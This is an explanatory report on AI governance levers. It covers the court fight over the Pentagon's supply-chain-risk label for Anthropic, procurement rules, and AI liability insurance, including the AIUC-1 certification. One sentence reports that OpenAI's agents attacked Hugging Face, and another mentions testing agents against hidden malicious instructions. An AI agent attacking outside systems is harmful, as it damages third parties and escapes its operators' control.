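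| Subject | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate an information technology product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
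| Notice to Anthropic | The government should have given it before acting | Giving it afterwards was enough |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation |

Lin relied heavily on the weakness of the government's evidence. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later argued instead that the danger lay in future versions of the model. Lin noted that the Department tests each new version before using it. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and she blocked both that order and Trump's government-wide ban.

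The appeals court was more worried about future versions. Anthropic trains each version to refuse certain tasks, and the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court also pointed out that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. But in the example Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

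For other developers, the most important part of the appeals court's ruling is its reading of the word "manipulate". According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, Judge Gregory Katsas read it to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without a bad motive. The question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Read this broadly, the statute could cover almost any developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government would still have to find that excluding a company was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

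Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deceptive and subversive acts, and that the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected, but held that the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the government can exclude a developer for writing its opposition to autonomous weapons into its contracts, but not for publishing an essay that argues the same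 position.

### Where the dispute stands

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts and from its contractors' work on those contracts. Contractors may use Claude for unrelated business, and other agencies may buy it.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of November 20 the court had not decided. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings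 that favoured the executive branch. The government is separately appealing to the Ninth Circuit against an injunction that Lin issued in March, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It told Lin that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if all the government's measures came back into force. But the D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 2,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Anthropic could therefore lose far more by keeping these two restrictions than by breaking its safety framework.

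### Who should decide on lawful military uses

The government argues that elected officials, not a vendor, should decide how the armed forces use weapons and software. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

This argument also has a practical version, which is that a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If that is accurate, the concern is serious. The Department also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told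 the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

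Anthropic agrees that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It claims only the right not to supply Claude for uses it considers unsafe, and it offered several times to help the Department switch to another vendor. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

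The Pentagon has also said it does not want to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the restrictions would have done little to limit what the military does. The Pentagon's best counterargument is that the two sides might disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, perhaps in the middle of an operation.

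That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Department was free to do, but a weaker reason to designate Anthropic a security risk. The government's strongest point is that other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from its systems. This could justify keeping Claude out of defence work, but not forbidding contractors to use it for unrelated civilian projects.

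### Federal purchasing rules outside the Pentagon

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-22, tells civilian agencies to write contracts that bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Several AI companies had already promised their business customers something similar, so the memo turns a duty that developers commonly claim into a contract term. Another memo, from December 2025, tells agencies buying language models to ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy and model documentation. It also requires contract terms on "ideological neutrality".

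The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a standard AI clause on March 6, 2026, a week after Trump's ban. The clause would take precedence over a vendor's own licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Vendors would have to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose", which would override their safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. A small company selling software built on someone else's model would also have to certify that the model's developer complied, and would risk a false claims suit over conduct it could not see or control.

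GSA delayed the clause and published a new draft in June that pulls back from the sweeping licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also requires the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a breach before terminating the contract for cause, and it caps the vendor's liability for the cost of removing its system. If GSA adopted this version, a vendor would have a better chance of selling to civilian agencies without giving up its usage policy, though the Pentagon's own policy would not change.

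### California's order on AI vendors

On March 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that uses California's buying power to encourage safeguards. Executive Order N-5-26 tells state agencies to develop certifications in which vendors "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" in three areas, according to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26*:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material;
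- harmful bias in models;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance.

A vendor that signs a false certification could face a suit under California's own false claims law, which also allows triple damages. But the order only gave agencies 120 days to recommend certifications that the state "may" use, and did not create any. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest". A company with weak safeguards might also meet the requirements by describing them honestly, as under SB 53.

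The order also responds to the Anthropic dispute. When the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk, California will review the label and decide for itself whether to keep buying from that company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026).

The rules favour different promises:

| Buyer | Promises it rewards | Promises it ignores | Promises it penalises |
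|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, under the "any lawful use" policy | None directly | Testing for severe risks | Restrictions on lawful military uses |
| Civilian federal agencies | Not training on government data; publishing a usage policy | Thresholds for severe risks | Restrictions on lawful uses, under GSA's March draft |
| California, under the 2026 order | Safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations | Thresholds for severe risks | None |

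These buyers give developers little reason to promise to withhold a dangerous model, the main promise in the early safety frameworks. Government buyers mostly care about how a model will behave in their own offices, whereas a released model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers everyone.

Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* warns that the federal government may be sceptical of California's requirements. Bias is one likely source of conflict, because a safeguard that California considers necessary could look like ideology to a federal agency. Surveillance may cause fewer problems, because California asks for safeguards against unlawful surveillance, and a company could provide those and still accept the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic's restriction went further than California's order by also covering lawful surveillance.

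## Insurance conditions for cyber security and for AI

The Pentagon could pressure Anthropic because it controlled contracts that the company wanted. Insurers have similar power over businesses that need cover, since many customers refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. Cyber insurers have used this power to demand security measures that the law did not require of most businesses. With AI, insurers have so far put more effort into excluding the risk than into setting conditions for covering it.

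### How an insurer enforces a practice

A company with insurance has less reason to prevent the losses that its insurer will pay for, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers have several ways to counter it:

- Application questions ask which precautions a company takes.
- Conditions in the policy are things the company must do to keep its cover or have a claim paid, such as reporting an attack promptly.
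- The insurer can set a lower price for a company that takes more care. It can also make the company pay the first part of each loss.
- Exclusions are kinds of loss that the insurer will not pay for at all.
- Rescission cancels a policy from the day it began, because the company gave a false answer when it applied. The insurer normally returns the premium and pays no claims.

An insurer can enforce a policy condition even if no statute requires the precaution, and it does not have to show that the public was misled. It can often refuse to pay and leave the company to sue. But insurers are protecting their own money, and if one rescinds a small software company's liability policy, people injured by its software may be left with nobody who can afford to compensate them.

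### Multi-factor login and the Travelers case

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Some regulated companies, including many banks, had to use it, but most American businesses did not. In May 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, shut down the country's largest oil pipeline for several days. Farella Braun + Martel's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication as a Prerequisite to Cyber Liability Coverage* reports that more cyber insurers then began to require multi-factor login.

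International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. On the application, ICS answered yes when asked whether it required multi-factor login for administrative or privileged access, according to Barton's *Cyber Insurance Rescission and Damages Exposure* (2023). Travelers issued a $1 million policy in April. In May ICS suffered a ransomware attack, apparently its second in two years, as the law firm Reed Smith (2022) noted.

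Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used multi-factor login to protect only its firewall, not its servers, according to another law firm, Browne Jacobson. Travelers refused to pay and sued on July 6 to rescind the policy, saying it would not have issued the policy if it had known (Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022)). Illinois law allows an insurer to rescind a policy if a false answer was meant to deceive the insurer or materially affected its decision to accept the risk (Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*). Travelers therefore did not have to prove that ICS had lied on purpose.

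No judge decided whether the answer was false, so the case is a weak precedent. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the two sides agreed in late August that the policy was void from the start and would cover no claims. ICS thus lost all its cover within two months of the lawsuit. By contrast, Facebook paid nothing when it first settled with the FTC over its privacy promises.

The case also shows an advantage insurers have over regulators. A company that writes its own privacy policy can choose vague words, whereas an insurer writes the question and can insist on a yes or no. ICS had apparently protected part of its network, and it might have been able to call that "appropriate" security, but the insurer did not ask whether its measures were appropriate.

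### Whether insurers' demands reduced losses

Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that multi-factor login cut the risk of account takeover by about 99%. This does not show that insurers' demands for it reduced losses, because some companies would have adopted it anyway and others may have claimed on the form that they used it when they didn't.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, largely accepts this account and adds that insurers never acquired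 the tools to see inside their customers' systems.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more optimistic. Cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they now agree on requiring certain measures, including multi-factor login. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. That is weak evidence of better security, since insurers can also profit by raising prices or covering less.

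Insurers can make security worse. After an attack, some insurers have provided lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, so that the findings cannot be used as evidence of negligence. This reduces the company's chance of losing a lawsuit but makes it less likely to learn how the attackers got in. Trout thinks the only real remedy is for governments to require more disclosure and assign liability more clearly.

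### Exclusions for generative AI

Many business insurance policies predate generative AI and do not mention it. These policies may therefore cover AI losses insurers never priced, which insurers call silent cover. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by an insurance start-up and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category.

Insurers have responded by seeking permission to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers and introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). It applies to any machine-learning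 system that can create content such as text, images or code (Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). If a chatbot company's general liability policy contained this exclusion, the insurer would probably not have to pay for a suit over a user's suicide.

More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators reportedly approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. Approval does not mean an insurer has added the exclusion to its policies. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

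Some exclusions are worded very broadly. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover merely because a claimant alleged that it had used AI. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Insurance for AI failures and the AIUC-1 standard

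A few insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018. It and the customer agree on a target for a particular system, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. This turns a vague claim that a product is reliable into a number that both sides can check. Armilla covers problems such as false answers and regulatory violations, for up to $25 million per customer. Another insurer, Beazley, asks how a company governs its use of AI before offering cover.

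These policies often leave out the businesses that most need them. AXA XL's policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS says this is because an insurer can more easily check a system that its customer controls.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind the July report on silent cover, has gone furthest in linking insurance to a safety standard. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Schellman, a firm that audits companies against the standard, describes three steps. First, AIUC helps a company fix gaps in its policies and technical controls. AIUC then attacks the working system to see whether it will make things up, leak data, misuse its tools, produce harmful output or follow malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. Finally, an independent auditor reviews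 the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

AIUC ties the price and availability of its insurance to the results, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and offers up to $50 million of cover per customer. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained a policy through AIUC-1 certification (AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*).

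AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, presents this as an alternative to both government regulation and developers' voluntary commitments, which he said companies were already abandoning (Fortune (2025)). But AIUC has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, so it earns more if more companies pass. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies they rated paid them. Unlike the rating agencies, AIUC can lose money when an AI agent it has certified fails, which gives it a reason to be strict.

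An AIUC-1 audit compares a particular product with AIUC's standard, and the company selling that product may have built it on another company's model. The audit does not test whether a frontier developer has followed its own safety framework.

### What cover frontier developers have

Frontier developers do not publish their insurance policies, so most of what is known comes from press reports and Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, bought through the broker Aon. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, according to Insurance Journal (2025). All of the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

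Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. Insurers can normally pay for one customer's large loss because most of their other customers have no losses at the same time. But thousands of businesses may use the same model, so a single fault could cause what Kalinich described as "1,000 or 10,000 losses" at once.

OpenAI has discussed setting aside investors' money in a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company (Dawn). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, that the company has made uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses, and that insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive. Anthropic has advertised for a head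 of insurance to build that part of the company "from the ground up", which suggests its arrangements were still fairly basic.

In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)).

### Whether insurers would make developers keep their safety promises

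Trout, who works for AIUC but did this research before joining, thinks insurers could correct several bad incentives. Developers are racing for market share, and each pays the full cost of its safety research while competitors get much of the benefit. Young companies also tend to neglect unlikely disasters. An insurer that would have to pay for such a disaster would have a reason to inspect the developer now, and could charge careless developers more years before anything went wrong.

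Nuclear power supports this argument. Insurers inspect American plants and rate their safety, and serious incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten, though public regulators deserve part of the credit. Nuclear insurers also had very little data for estimating risk. By the 1970s they expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, those rates would mean an incident every four years and every 200 years, respectively.

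The lack of loss data is therefore a less serious objection than it appears, especially since insurers can test an AI model much more cheaply than a reactor. But models change quickly, and insurers may not get access to the most dangerous ones. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions left insurers unable to evaluate frontier models.

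Low policy limits are a bigger problem. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $200 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $2 billion of expected harm a year (1% × $200 billion), so it is worth having. But if the policy pays at most $300 million, the safeguard saves the insurer only $3 million a year (1% × $300 million). The insurer would not offer a discount larger than that, so the developer would still be at least $97 million a year worse off.

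The insurer could instead refuse to cover a developer that lacked the safeguard. That threat could sway a small company, but Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, so $300 million is less than four days' revenue. Insurers would gain more from the safeguard if the policy were much larger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover in total. At that limit, the safeguard would save insurers $200 million a year, enough to pay for it twice over.

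Even a large policy would not help if it excluded the disaster in question. Trout expects that existing policies will almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions overlap heavily with the disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent. An insurer that will never pay for an attack on a power grid gains nothing by checking whether a developer tested its model for that danger. If its policy covers claims over copyright or over how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, it has more reason to care about those.

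Developers that insure themselves through captives will not face an independent insurer. Trout would prefer them to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own jointly. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so would want them to be careful. If developers refused to form one, the government could require them to carry insurance against catastrophes. A mutual would probably inspect developers more strictly than a captive would, but competing developers would have to show it information about their models that they now keep secret.

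No insurer is publicly known to require a frontier developer to comply with the safety framework that the developer has published. An insurer could have done so privately, since these insurance policies are confidential. Insurers that cover directors and officers may have the most reason to ask for this, because shareholders can sue if a company misleads them about safety.

An insurer could easily write such a requirement by asking on its application whether the developer had run every test in its framework before each release in the past year. A developer that falsely answered yes could lose its cover, as ICS did. A developer could also weaken its framework until yes was a truthful answer, so a careful insurer would name the tests it wanted instead of relying on the developer's list.
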